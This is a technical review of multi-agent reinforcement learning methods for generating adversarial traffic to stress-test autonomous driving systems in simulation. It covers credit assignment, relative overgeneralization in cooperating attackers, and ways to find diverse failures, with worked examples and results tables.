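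After a failure, the first method identifies which attackers contributed by rerunning the scene with one attacker at a time. If the tested vehicle still fails, that attacker could have caused the failure alone. The method then tests pairs of the attackers that didn't cause a failure alone, and so on up to a chosen limit. If no attacker is sufficient alone, testing every single attacker and every pair takes six reruns with three attackers and 55 with ten.

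Next, the method spreads the reward over the steps of the run in proportion to exp(−βd), where d is the attacker's distance from the tested vehicle. This gives an attacker feedback throughout the run instead of only at the end. But it undervalues help from further away, such as a car closing an escape lane well ahead, which could be essential to the crash. With β = 2, the value in Wachi's simpler test environment, an attacker half a unit further away than its partner receives 37% as much reward.

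The third technique stores successful and failed runs in separate buffers. Failures are rare early in training, so a single buffer would contain few of them. Wachi drew half of each training batch from the failures at first and three-quarters later.

The test took place on a two-lane, one-way coastal road in the AirSim simulator, and both accidents and very late arrivals counted as failures. The tested vehicle failed in 78.1% of 1,000 runs with one attacker and 84.5% with two. The attackers themselves failed in only about 3%, so they were not simply crashing into things. Without the three techniques, the tested vehicle failed in 5.4% of runs with one attacker and 6.9% with two. The way the attackers received their reward therefore affected the failure rate far more than the number of attackers did.

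The gain of 6 percentage points from adding a second attacker may not be real. In the one-attacker test, adding the step that identifies the responsible attackers raised the failure rate from 42.3% to 65.6%. This step should have made almost no difference, because there was only one attacker to identify. Chance differences between training runs could explain the increase, and if they can reach 23 points, they could easily produce a gain of 6.

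Liu and colleagues raise a different objection, arguing that the personal reward is too restrictive because it discourages attackers from exploring many interactions and rules out failures that are the tested vehicle's fault. They add that Wachi tested only simple drivers and did not demonstrate any cooperation. The objection is plausible, since an attacker that loses points by arriving late has a reason not to drive slowly and block a lane. The strength of the effect depends on α, and Liu and colleagues did not run Wachi's method on their own roads to check it. Their own reward also restricts attackers, because it penalizes every lane change.

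### What a second and third attacker added in STARS

Liu and colleagues tested four driving systems in a simplified traffic simulator. Two were planners that calculate the best action from a simplified model of the road, one using value iteration and the other using robust value iteration, a more cautious version. The other two learned to drive by reinforcement learning, one with PPO and one with D3QN, a variant of the deep Q-network. All four are small research models, much simpler than systems like TransFuser.

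In tests with fewer attackers, an ordinary car replaced each missing attacker, so the amount of traffic stayed the same and cannot explain any improvement.

The table gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded. The "two separate chances" column is a rough estimate of the success rate for two attackers that each have an independent chance of causing a crash and do not help each other. It is calculated as 1 − (1 − p)², where p is the one-attacker rate.

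| Driver and road | One attacker | Two separate chances | Two attackers | Three attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, highway | 47.9% | 72.8% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Value iteration, merge | 20.2% | 36.3% | 77.2% | 88.0% |
| Value iteration, roundabout | 12.6% | 23.5% | 19.8% | 25.6% |
| Robust value iteration, highway | 47.1% | 72.0% | 74.6% | 85.5% |
| Robust value iteration, merge | 32.3% | 54.2% | 81.4% | 90.3% |
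| Robust value iteration, roundabout | 13.1% | 24.5% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| PPO, highway | 1.9% | 3.7% | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO, merge | 0% | 0% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| PPO, roundabout | 1.6% | 3.1% | 9.7% | 11.3% |
| D3QN, highway | 13.6% | 25.4% | 27.8% | 58.2% |
| D3QN, merge | 6.8% | 13.2% | 13.0% | 31.0% |
| D3QN, roundabout | 8.6% | 16.4% | 7.3% | 20.8% |

A second attacker raised the success rate in 11 of the 12 cases, but probably for different reasons. Against value iteration on the highway, the rate rose from 47.9% to 76.1%, about what two attackers acting independently would achieve. Liu and colleagues explain that this planner makes many risky lane changes, so an attacker only has to drive close by in the next lane. At the merge, the rate rose from 20.2% to 77.2%, far more than independent attackers would achieve, which suggests that the attackers were helping each other.

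Against the PPO driver on the highway, adding a second attacker made almost no difference, and three attackers succeeded in only 3.7% of runs. The driver may be good at this task, or the attackers may have failed to find its weaknesses. At the merge, a single attacker never succeeded, while two succeeded in 3.2% of runs. That rate is low, but it is the clearest sign in the experiment that a team can find failures that one attacker misses.

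The D3QN driver was less vulnerable to two attackers than to one at the roundabout. On the highway, it did much worse against three attackers than against two, and worse than the 35.6% that three independent chances would give. The benefit of a larger team therefore depends on the driver and the road. Liu and colleagues do not say how many training runs they averaged, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training.

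Liu and colleagues did not train the same number of attackers without a shared critic, or with a single controller, so their experiment can't show whether MAPPO was responsible for the cooperation. A higher success rate also doesn't show that the attackers found more failure types. They do describe two different highway crashes that the same trained policy caused from different starting positions, so the policy did more than repeat one trick. But they did not count the failure types or compare the number with a single attacker's.

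### MARL-OT and the reward for surrounding a car

Liang and Zheng (2025), in *MARL-OT*, used MADDPG to train three attackers to surround the tested vehicle. The reward function compares areas to determine whether the vehicle is inside the triangle formed by the attackers. Lines from the vehicle to the attackers form three smaller triangles, whose areas add up to that of the large triangle if the vehicle is inside it and to more if it is outside. The attackers earn reward for approaching the vehicle and closing in, and a large bonus for surrounding it at close range.

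Training took about 15 minutes on one graphics card, largely because the setup was simple. The vehicles moved freely on a plane without roads, and the target was a learner rewarded for getting away. The attackers never trained against the driving system they later tested, so they learned to surround a car rather than exploit a particular weakness.

During the test, a fixed rule converts each attacker's movement into an ordinary action, such as braking or changing lane. When an attacker reaches a suitable position near the tested vehicle, it switches to one of four scripted manoeuvres. For example, an attacker diagonally ahead moves into the tested vehicle's lane and then slows down, brakes or changes lane again, with equal probability. Another rule makes attackers brake if they come too close to another car.

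Liang and Zheng tested a rule-based driver in the MetaDrive simulator on four-lane roads, with 200 runs per road and five repetitions. They compared their cooperating attackers with three attackers trained separately and three that chose actions at random.

| Violation rate | Team | Separate learners | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 10.1% | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Roundabout | 10.3% | 5.1% | 2.2% |
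| Merge | 11.1% | 11.0% | 5.4% |
| T-intersection | 11.1% | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| Circular road | 14.9% | 7.8% | 0.6% |
| Intersection | 9.3% | 8.2% | 1.7% |
| Mixed route | 13.0% | 7.9% | 0.8% |

The team did about twice as well as the separate learners on four roads, but barely better at the merge. This may be because a merge already squeezes the cars together, so the attackers don't need to coordinate to do it. Even random actions caused a violation there in 5.4% of runs.

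The comparison with separate learners is closer to what a tester needs than anything in STARS, because both sides have the same number of attackers. It does not isolate the effect of cooperation, though. Liang and Zheng say the separate learners used the same conversion into ordinary driving actions, but they do not mention giving those learners the four scripted manoeuvres. If only the team had the scripts, they could account for much of its lead.

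The definition of a violation also favours the team. A crash or an extremely abnormal path counted only if at least two surrounding vehicles within 2 metres had helped cause it. A crash caused by a single attacker did not count, even if the tested vehicle was clearly at fault. Attackers trained to surround a car will meet this condition more often than attackers that were not.

The number of lanes also had a large effect. On a straight road, the same method reached 21.1% with two lanes, 15.1% with three and 10.1% with four. This fits the idea that a team works by blocking escape routes, since three cars can block two lanes much more easily than four lanes.

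Some of the resulting failures look useful, such as one in which the tested vehicle reversed on the road because attackers were ahead of it and to its left. Others are hard to blame on the driving system, such as one in which a slow attacker suddenly stopped because of its script and the tested vehicle hit it. Five experienced testers still gave the scenes a median realism score above 4 out of 5 on every type of road. Liang and Zheng did not count failure types. Much of the variety in their scenes comes from the four scripts and the random choices inside them rather than from what the attackers learned.

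### Rewarding attackers for taking away space

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Evolving Scenario Generation Method based on Dual-modal Driver Model*, also reward attackers for restricting the tested vehicle, but train them against the driving system itself. The attackers drive normally most of the time, but switch to adversarial driving when they come within 22.5 metres of the tested vehicle, ahead or behind, and are no more than two lanes away.

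Training has two stages. One car first learns to follow traffic, change lanes and merge. Twelve cars then train together against the driving system, sharing one policy and one critic. While they are near the tested vehicle, they earn a common reward for reducing the space in front of it and in the lanes on either side:

reward for a side lane = (d₀² − d₁²) / 400

reward for the lane ahead = (e₀² − e₁²) / 4000

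Here d is the lengthwise distance to the nearest car in that side lane, e is the distance to the car ahead, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the action. Reducing the distance from 20 metres to 10 earns 0.75 points in a side lane but only 0.075 directly ahead, so the reward is mainly for closing the escape lanes. The attackers near the tested vehicle share the reward equally, so if there are three, each gets 0.25 for the side-lane move.

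An attacker gets no reward for a crash and loses 3 points if it causes one. It also loses 0.3 points for changing into a lane where another car is within 10 metres. These penalties discourage ramming but still allow lane changes, which STARS in effect bans.

In one of the crashes, an attacker overtook the tested vehicle on the right and moved in front of it. At the same time, a second attacker moved into the space the first had left. The tested vehicle tried to escape to the right and hit the second attacker. Neither attacker had to drive very aggressively to cause the crash.

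Blame is less clear in one crash involving three attackers. The tested vehicle changed lane to avoid a car cutting in ahead, and a fast attacker hit it from behind. Wu and colleagues blame the tested vehicle, because the attacker was less than 5 metres away and could not have stopped in time. But the attackers had created the situation the tested vehicle was trying to escape.

In 500 simulated rounds on a four-lane highway, Wu and colleagues found 429 dangerous scenes, 206 of them crashes. The rest were near misses, in which the tested vehicle was less than half a second from a collision. Traffic controlled by a standard lane-changing model produced 129 dangerous scenes, and traffic controlled by an earlier learned model produced 145. Neither model was designed to create danger, so the comparison shows that adversarial training works, but not how much of the improvement came from cooperation.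 Measuring that would require testing the same attackers with individual rewards.

Chen, Wang and colleagues had previously studied an emergency in which only the car ahead braked, and found that the tested vehicles could easily learn an effective response. In *Red-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Braking Scenario* (2025), they therefore also turned the surrounding cars into attackers, which interfere with the tested vehicle's escape while obeying traffic rules. Their method estimates a threat zone around the tested vehicle and uses it to encourage more dangerous actions. They report that the method significantly affected the safety of the tested vehicles' decisions and produced a variety of unusual failures.

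### Coordinated paths without learned policies

Cars can also act together without learning as a team. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents ScenGE, which starts with a single threat written by a language model, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck. ScenGE then records ordinary traffic around the scene and selects the cars whose movements matter most to the tested vehicle and the threat. An optimizer changes part of each selected car's path to bring the car closer to the tested vehicle, keep its motion smooth and place it between the tested vehicle and the threat.

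A team of attackers can block the tested vehicle's view, which a lone attacker cannot easily do. One car hides a pedestrian while another occupies the lane the tested vehicle would need. The disadvantage is that the cars follow fixed paths during the test and cannot react to the tested vehicle.

ScenGE offers one of the few direct comparisons of team size. Against three drivers trained by reinforcement learning, the average collision rate was 80.3% when the optimizer changed the paths of two cars, 82.0% with four and 78.1% with six. Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest that six cars get in each other's way and create obvious chaos, which makes the tested vehicle drive more cautiously.

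The difference between two and four cars is too small to support a firm conclusion. Each rate seems to come from running three drivers through 800 scenes. Even if all 2,400 runs were independent, the difference of 1.7 percentage points would have a standard error of about 1.1. The real uncertainty is greater because many of the scenes are variations on the same routes. The drop with six cars is larger, but that uncertainty affects it too.

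They also tested LMDrive, a driving system built on a large language model. Its average driving score fell from 87.7 on routes without an attack to 83.7 with the single threat and 80.4 with the supporting cars. The single threat accounted for 4.0 points of that 7.3-point drop. The reported variation was about 5 points in both attack conditions, so it is uncertain whether the supporting cars made any difference.

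KG-ASG, by Wang and colleagues, allows only one primary attacker to touch the tested vehicle. Its attackers do not learn driving policies either. The method assigns their roles and then selects each car's path from 32 candidates. Its attacks succeeded 92.6% of the time when the tested vehicle replayed a recorded drive, but only 39.0% of the time against a driver trained by reinforcement learning. The lower rate was still better than that of most other methods in the comparison, but a team that blocks a fixed path can fail when the tested vehicle takes another one.

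KG-ASG partly compensates by attacking again if the tested vehicle escapes, for up to five rounds. It uses the vehicle's actual path to plan the next attack. This raised the success rate by 7 to 14 percentage points against three reactive controllers. Part of the gain comes from the feedback and part from having more attempts.

Teams of attackers can have nearly the same success rate but differ in how they cause crashes, as one of the method's internal comparisons shows. A version without the full set of rules succeeded in 92.8% of scenes, and the complete version in 92.6%. But the share in which the primary attacker caused the crash, with no traffic violation and no contact by a supporting car, was 68.8% without the full rules and 92.2% with them.

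### Which failures actually need a team

A scene can have several attackers without all of them contributing to the failure. Wu and colleagues examined 414 dangerous scenes from a method designed for cooperation, in which the attackers had reduced the tested vehicle's space. Only one attacker was involved in 64.5% of the scenes, so the attackers did not cooperate in those. Two were involved in 30.7% and three in 4.8%.

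Wu and colleagues also tried to measure variety by dividing the area around the tested vehicle into ten zones and recording which zones the attackers were in when they began to take away space. The 127 scenes with two attackers contained 23 combinations of positions, and the 20 scenes with three attackers contained 16, so the attackers did not always use the same formation. There could still be fewer types of failure than formations, because a driving system that never checks its blind spot could fail in many of these formations for the same reason.

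There is also no baseline for the 23 combinations, so the variety might be no more than random traffic on a four-lane road would produce. Because the measure depends only on the cars' positions, it would work for any traffic. Wu and colleagues nonetheless argue that they could not apply it to the ordinary traffic models, since nobody can tell whether those cars intended to attack.

Wachi's reruns offer a better way to find out what a team contributes. A tester can rerun each crash and replace one or more attackers with ordinary cars, as Liu and colleagues did in their comparison. If the tested vehicle still crashes with one attacker left, a single-attacker search could in principle have found the failure. The crashes that no longer happen needed a team, and the tester can sort them into failure types and compare them with what a single attacker found on the same budget.

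Checking 100 crashes involving three attackers, with six reruns per crash and five minutes per run, would take 50 hours on one simulator, not counting repeat runs to allow for flaky results.

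## How a cooperating team gets stuck in its own local optimum

A lone attacker often repeats one crash because nothing rewards it for finding a different one. A team has the additional problem that it can settle on a worse attack even after its members have tried a better one, because the better attack fails whenever any member does not join in. Researchers call this *relative overgeneralization*.

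### The pincer game

Suppose two attackers drive near the tested vehicle. Each can pincer (close in from one side, hoping that its partner closes in from the other), brake or follow. Both receive the same payoff:

| | Partner pincers | Partner brakes | Partner follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pincer** | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| **Brake** | −10 | 5 | 4 |
| **Follow** | −10 | 4 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. A pincer exposes a serious fault if both attackers carry it out. If only one does, the result is just an unfair cut-in, which the reward penalizes. Braking exposes a lesser fault and avoids the penalty unless the partner attempts the pincer.

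Early in training, both attackers choose more or less at random. Against a random partner, the average payoffs are:

- pincering: (10 − 10 − 10)/3 = −3.33
- braking: (−10 + 5 + 4)/3 = −0.33
- following: (−10 + 4 + 0)/3 = −2

Both attackers therefore learn to brake, and they earn 5 instead of 10. Neither can improve on this alone, since pincering while the other brakes loses 10 points and following earns only 4.

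If the partner pincers with probability q and otherwise brakes, pincering earns 10q − 10(1 − q) on average and braking earns −10q + 5(1 − q). Pincering is better only if q is above 3/7, or about 43%. Random exploration never raises q that high, because even a fully random partner pincers only a third of the time. If each attacker normally brakes but independently acts at random in 5% of runs, they pincer together once in 3,600 runs on average, and one of them pincers alone about 118 times as often.

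*Greedy based Value Representation for Optimal Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result from experiments with payoff tables. With enough exploration, training had only one possible end point, but it was not always the best one.

The team gets stuck because each attacker evaluates its own manoeuvre separately. A single controller that chose for both cars could compare all nine combinations directly and find the complete pincer, which scores highest.

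### Why a central critic is not enough

MADDPG's critics receive every attacker's actions, so they can learn that the complete pincer is worth 10. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (Wei, Wicke and colleagues, 2018) explains why the attackers can still end up braking. When MADDPG adjusts one attacker's policy, it takes the partners' actions from stored runs. If the partners braked in most of those runs, the critic correctly estimates that pincering would have gone badly there, and the policy moves away from it.

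In one test, two agents play a one-step game in which each chooses a number. The reward has a broad hill, worth 0 at the top, and a much narrower peak worth 10. From almost every starting point, the slope leads to the broad hill. MADDPG did not reach the narrow peak in any of 50 runs.

MAPPO, the method behind STARS, can fail in the same way. In a game where the best payoff is 11 per step, it converged to 7.

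### Partners that change during training

In the pincer game, pincering is worth −3.33 while the partner acts at random and −10 once the partner has learned to brake. It would be worth 10 if the partner learned to pincer. Each value is correct for its stage of training, but an attacker that learns from stored runs mixes them.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the traffic's response to attacker i as

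P_i(s′ | s, a_i) = Σ P(s′ | s, a_i, a_others) · π_others(a_others | s)

The first factor describes how the scene responds to everyone's actions, and it stays the same. The second is the partners' policy, which changes throughout training.

Training the attackers in turn, with the others held fixed, can still leave the team stuck in a local optimum. Wei and colleagues describe an older method of this kind that is guaranteed to reach a point where no agent can improve alone. Both attackers braking is such a point, because the best reply to a partner that always brakes is to brake.

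In CARS, Xiao and colleagues train only the active attacker's policy and keep the policies of all the other cars fixed. This makes learning more stable because the attacker's partners don't change, but the other cars cannot learn to help.

### Which attacker deserves the credit

A shared reward also goes to attackers that had no influence on the crash, as in STARS, so training reinforces whatever they happened to be doing. This mistaken credit averages out only over many simulated runs.

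In a team of three, an attacker may also stop learning anything useful once its two partners cause crashes reliably, because it then earns the full reward whatever it does. The test is then effectively a two-attacker test, even though three attackers are in the scene. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* names reward allocation as a problem in training several attackers and leaves training with a reward allocation scheme to future work.

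Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, measure each attacker's contribution by replaying the scene without its attack. If U is the tested vehicle's score, they calculate

individual credit = U(without this attacker) − U(with all attackers)

team credit = U(without any attackers) − U(with all attackers)

and reward each attacker with a weighted sum of the two. Suppose the tested vehicle scores 1 if it avoids a crash and 0 if it does not. When a crash needs both attackers, removing either one prevents it, so each gets an individual credit of 1. A bystander gets 0. But if either attacker could have caused the crash alone, removing one changes nothing, and both get an individual credit of 0. The team credit ensures that they still receive something. It would also reward a bystander, so the weights matter.

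The attackers in this method come from a model that predicts how traffic moves. Each car has a label, "attacker" or "background", and changing a car's label produces the replay. This is similar to Wachi's reruns, but the method assigns credit by degree and includes near misses as well as crashes.

Nie and colleagues tested a learned planner against attackers trained with this reward and attackers trained with a single shared one. The planner's average score in the worst fifth of scenes was 0.926 in normal traffic, 0.897 against attackers with the shared reward and 0.776 against attackers with individual and team credit. Individual and team credit therefore led attackers to lower the score about five times as much. The attackers with the shared reward also drove more erratically, straying almost eight times as far from recorded driving.

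The method uses at most two attackers and adds the second only if a classifier predicts that it will help, which happened in 34% of scenes. With one attacker everywhere, the score in the worst scenes was 0.872. Using two everywhere lowered it to 0.756, slightly below the 0.776 for the selective method, but made the driving less realistic. Most of the benefit of a second attacker thus came from about a third of the scenes. (The selection was much less strict when the attackers ran in a full simulator, where about 1.9 were active on average.)

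These figures measure how much the planner's score fell. Nie and colleagues did not count failure types or check whether a better joint attack existed. Their results therefore support careful credit assignment but do not show that it prevents relative overgeneralization.

### The growth of joint actions

With five actions each, three attackers have 125 possible combinations per step, and ten attackers have almost 10 million. If an attack requires three attackers to take particular actions for three steps in a row, random choices produce it about once in 2 million attempts.

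Larger teams also make the pincer trap worse. If the pincer earns 10 when every attacker joins in and −10 otherwise, its average payoff with partners that act at random is −3.33 for two attackers, −7.78 for three and −9.26 for four.

*Value decomposition* is a common way to avoid learning a value for every combination. In its simplest form, each attacker has its own values, and the team's value is their sum:

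Q(a₁, a₂) = U₁(a₁) + U₂(a₂)

If the team's value is the sum of one value per attacker, three attackers with five actions each need 15 numbers per situation instead of 125. However, a sum cannot represent a manoeuvre that is good only in combination with another. If all nine combinations in the pincer game occur equally often, the best-fitting sum gives the complete pincer a value of −4.8, the lowest of all, and joint braking 1.2. Wan and colleagues show that a more flexible decomposition, which only requires the team's value to rise with each member's value, has the same weakness.

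### The penalty for trying alone

The trap in the pincer game depends on the −10 payoff for an incomplete pincer. If that payoff were 0, pincering would average 3.33 against a random partner, compared with 3 for braking, so both attackers would learn to pincer.

Experiments also suggest that the penalty matters a great deal. Zhu and colleagues trained two agents to enter a target area together, with a penalty if one entered alone. When they raised the penalty from 0.2 to 0.5, the average return of a standard optimistic method fell from −19 to −50. Wan and colleagues tested several StarCraft battles, where the reward contains no such penalty, and found that ordinary value decomposition did about as well as methods that can represent every combination.

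In driving tests, the penalties that discourage ramming and unfair cut-ins can also punish the first half of a joint attack. A tester could start with a small penalty and raise it once the attackers have learned to coordinate, but they might learn to ram the tested vehicle before then. Rewarding each attacker for getting into position, as MARL-OT does, may be safer.

### Learning less from bad results

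Most remedies keep the reward unchanged and alter how attackers learn from it. The oldest is *optimism*, which gives less weight to bad results because a partner may have caused them. One early method raises its value estimates but never lowers them. After the first complete pincer, its estimate for pincering stays at 10, however often the partner fails to join in.

*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to MAPPO. Normally, a negative advantage A makes an action less likely. The paper's version replaces A with max(A, 0), so a negative advantage no longer directly makes the action less likely.

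The table shows how often each attacker pincers if both start at random and learn from exact average updates with a step size of 1:

| Updates | Ordinary | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 19% | 37% |
| 2 | 3% | 41% |
| 3 | 1% | 53% |
| 5 | 1% | 93% |

The optimistic attackers escape the local optimum by a fairly small margin. Braking still gains more than pincering in their first update, and pincering overtakes braking only because both attackers use pincering more often.

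Zhao and colleagues' optimistic method outperformed strong existing methods on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the other six. Two general exploration methods failed on the same payoff games as MAPPO, so the improvement did not come simply from trying more actions. The optimistic method learned more slowly at first on the simulated robots because it discards the information in bad results.

Optimism can also mislead attackers when results depend on luck. Suppose a lone swerve earns 12 points in one run out of 20 and −10 in the rest. Its average is −8.9, but a method that only raises its estimates would estimate its value at 12, higher than the complete pincer. This could happen in practice because driving simulators often give different results for the same test. Zhao and colleagues suggest replacing A with max(ηA, A), with η between 0 and 1, which shrinks negative values of A but does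 not discard them. They did not test this with random rewards.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give optimism a firmer mathematical basis. Instead of the average result, they use

value = (1/β) · ln(average of exp(β · result))

which gives more weight to good results as β rises. Against a random partner, pincering is worth 1.4 and braking 1.6 if β is 0.1. If β is 0.3, pincering is worth 6.4 and braking 3.2. A little optimism is therefore not enough to escape the trap.

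Their method found the better joint plan in a small grid world, where they could calculate the values exactly. On a task in which two agents balance a ball, it scored 169.2, against 167.9 for an earlier optimistic method and 167.1 for ordinary independent learning. With only ten training runs per method, the lead over the earlier optimistic method could easily be due to chance.

### Considering what a better partner would have done

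MaxMax Q-learning, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, works out what could have happened with a better partner. Each agent trains two networks to predict a low and a high value for every number that describes the next state. It then draws possible next states from this range, adds the one that actually occurred, and learns from the best:

target = max over s′ of [R(s, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

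The first maximum picks the most favourable next state, and the second picks the agent's best action in that state. After a failed pincer, the attacker could in effect learn from the position it would have reached if its partner had also closed in.

When Zhu and colleagues raised the penalty for entering the target area alone, this method's return fell only from −16 to −18. It also maintained its performance in a simple movement game as the number of agents rose from two to five. But the number of samples it needs can grow exponentially with the number of values that describe the state, and describing a traffic scene takes many values. The range also includes variation in the tested vehicle's response, so an attacker could learn to rely on a mistake that the driving system rarely makes.

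Wei and colleagues instead let each agent learn a policy over joint actions and carry out its own part. Their multiagent soft Q-learning gives each joint action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α). At α = 5, this rule would choose the complete pincer 46% of the time, and at α = 1 almost 99%. Training starts with a high α, so that the agents search widely, and then lowers it. The method found the better peak in 72% of 50 runs, while MADDPG failed in all of them. However, every agent has to model the joint action space, which grows quickly with the size of the team.

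Agents can also choose parts of different plans. *Negotiated Reasoning* (Sheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two equally good joint actions. Suppose the left attacker can block while the right one brakes, or the other way round. If each picks a plan at random, they will both block or both brake half the time.

Sheng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a team avoids relative overgeneralization if each agent's model of its partners matches their behavior. In their method, agents propose actions and revise them over several rounds in response to one another. A neural network then learns to reproduce the outcome in one step, which is faster but only approximates the procedure in the proof.

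### Repairing value decomposition

A network could learn a separate value for every combination of the agents' actions, but this is impractical for larger teams. Wan and colleagues tested three such methods in a game with four agents and twelve actions each, which gives 20,736 combinations, and found that the methods' errors did not fall during training.

Their own method, greedy-based value representation, keeps the decomposition but changes what it learns. It assigns the same value, slightly below that of the current plan, to every combination of actions that is worse than the plan. If the current plan is for both attackers to brake, which earns 5 points, an incomplete pincer might count as 4.5 instead of −10. If all combinations were equally common, pincering would then average 6.33 points and braking 4.67.

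But a team that has learned to brake rarely produces a complete pincer. The method therefore stores runs that beat the current plan and replays them more often. Giving these runs more weight instead would not work well, because the weight needed grows exponentially with the number of agents and was about 660 in one example with four agents.

Wan and colleagues tested the method on a game in which predators receive a penalty for catching prey alone. The method succeeded at all three penalty levels, while two ordinary decomposition methods failed at every level. It can replay the better combination only after finding it through exploration.

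### What has been tried on driving

Most of these experiments used games or simulated robots:

| Remedy | Tested on |
|---|---|
| Ignoring negative advantages (Zhao and colleagues) | Payoff games, simulated robots, a cooking game |
| Risk-seeking values (Zhang and colleagues) | A grid world, ball balancing |
| MaxMax Q-learning (Zhu and colleagues) | Simple movement games, a simulated robot |
| Multiagent soft Q-learning (Wei and colleagues) | A one-step game |
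| Negotiated reasoning (Sheng and colleagues) | Simple movement games |
| Greedy-based value representation (Wan and colleagues) | Payoff games, predator and prey, StarCraft |
| Individual and team credit (Nie and colleagues) | Driving |

Only the credit method and Wachi's reruns were tested on driving. Zhang and colleagues list autonomous driving and a combination with MAPPO as future work. Optimistic MAPPO would probably be the easiest to try, because it changes one line of an algorithm that testers already use.

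Adding an attacker makes new joint attacks possible, but it also creates new local optima. In the pincer game, if the partner were an ordinary car that always followed, the lone attacker's best option would be to brake for 4 points. Training the partner as well raises the best possible score to 10, but the team can now get stuck at 5.

In the STARS roundabout tests, two attackers did slightly worse than one against the D3QN driver. Two attackers should be able to do at least as well as one, since the second could drive like ordinary traffic. The team may have got stuck in a local optimum with a worse joint policy, or the difference may be due to chance.

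A tester can look for this kind of trap by changing two attackers' actions at once. With three attackers and five actions each, there are 12 ways to change one attacker's action at a given step and 48 ways to change two. If some double change improves the result and no single change does, the team is stuck. The tester can then restart training with both attackers scripted to try the new manoeuvre often enough for each to learn that it works (half the runs would be enough in the pincer game).

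## Training separate attackers for different failures

For a tester who wants a list of faults, several attackers stuck at different local optima can be more useful than one at the best optimum, provided each optimum is a different way to make the tested vehicle fail. Getting attackers to converge to different optima is difficult. Researchers have variously left this to chance, rewarded failures unlike earlier ones, restarted the search far from earlier attempts, kept an archive with one slot for each kind of test, or assigned each attacker its own type of crash.

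### A hundred attackers from random starting points

In 2020, Chen and colleagues trained 100 attackers against each of two systems that changed lanes to the left, relying on chance for the attackers to find different failures. Each attacker was a single controller for all three surrounding cars, not a team of separate learners.

They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the single-agent method that MADDPG extends, but left out its random noise, because exploration takes a lot of simulation and serves mainly to escape local optima, which they wanted to collect. Their procedure was:

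1. Give the attacker's policy and critic random initial weights.
2. Train them without exploration.
3. Stop when the attacker has converged, or when its return in a run reaches a set level.
4. Save the policy and start again with new random weights.

Afterwards they clustered the attackers by the traffic situations they created. (Their rule for setting the clustering threshold starts from an approximate number of clusters, so the tester's expectations influence how many types come out.)

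Both tested drivers completed more than 99% of their lane changes in ordinary traffic. One, which had learned when to change lanes by reinforcement learning, went from a 99.2% success rate to a 90.6% crash rate against the attackers. It sometimes hit the car ahead or the car in the target lane, or stopped although it had room to move over. The other driver followed a fixed rule about how large a gap it needed. Its success rate fell to 7.1% against the attackers, but it avoided a crash in most runs. The attackers mainly blocked it, with two cars holding it up in front while the car behind closed the gap.

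The 90.6% shows that the attackers were effective, but 100 copies of one attack could have produced the same average. Chen and colleagues infer from the attackers' different returns at the end of training that they had learned different attacks, but returns can also differ because one attacker carries out the same attack better than another. The two kinds of mistake by the learned driver are better evidence of variety. Chen and colleagues did not check how many of the 100 attackers they needed, or whether leaving out exploration helped. As the restart calculation showed, even ten plain restarts can find a rare failure type much more often than one run.

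### Rewarding failures unlike the earlier ones

A more direct method is to give the search a bonus for new kinds of failure. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, added such a bonus to adaptive stress testing, which otherwise looks for the most likely failure. When a run ends in a failure, the search earns

(γ/μ) · [D(τ, τ₁) + … + D(τ, τ_μ)]

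where τ is the new trajectory, τ₁ to τ_μ are stored failures, and γ here sets the size of the bonus and is not a discount factor. To compute the distance D, the method cuts both trajectories into the same number of segments, finds the centre of each segment and averages the distances between matching centres. If the new failure is 2 metres from one stored failure and 6 metres from another, the bonus is 4γ.

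They tested this on a crosswalk with two pedestrians and two cars, one following the other. The search returned 25 failures with each reward:

| Failure | Ordinary reward | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian, car's fault | 0 | 4 |
| Pedestrian comes too close to a car, pedestrian's fault | 25 | 15 |
| The two cars come too close to each other | 0 | 6 |

With the ordinary reward, every failure was a pedestrian walking up to a car that had already stopped. Adding a bonus for dissimilar failures revealed two faults in the driving system, weak braking at the crosswalk and following too closely. However, 15 of the 25 failures were still the pedestrian's fault, because the bonus did not depend on who was responsible. Corso, Du and colleagues tested a separate reward for failures for which the driving system was responsible, but left combining it with the bonus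 for later work.

Averaging the distances can also reward repetition. Suppose the search has stored nine nearly identical failures and one outlier 10 metres from them. An exact repeat of the outlier scores (9 × 10 + 0)/10 = 9, while a new kind of failure 5 metres from all ten scores 5. Using the distance to the *nearest* stored failure would avoid this, since the repeat would score 0 and the new failure 5.

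Testers could use the same bonus to train an ensemble one attacker at a time, rewarding each attacker more for failures unlike those of earlier attackers. But the attackers could still reach the same fault by very different paths.

### Restarting far from earlier attempts

Random restarts can lead back to an attack the search has already found. *AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) restarts the search in a place it has not yet tried. It uses a genetic algorithm to evolve scripts for its attackers, but a tester could choose starting points for learned attackers in the same way.

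The algorithm looks for scripts that reduce the tested vehicle's safety margin, which is the distance it can travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs to stop. When a script comes close to causing a crash, the main search pauses and a local search tries variations of that script for a few generations. If the score stops improving on the average of the last five generations, the algorithm treats this as a local optimum and restarts. To restart, it generates 1,000 random scripts and selects those whose paths would differ most from the paths in all earlier scenarios. This comparison takes little computation because it needs no simulation.

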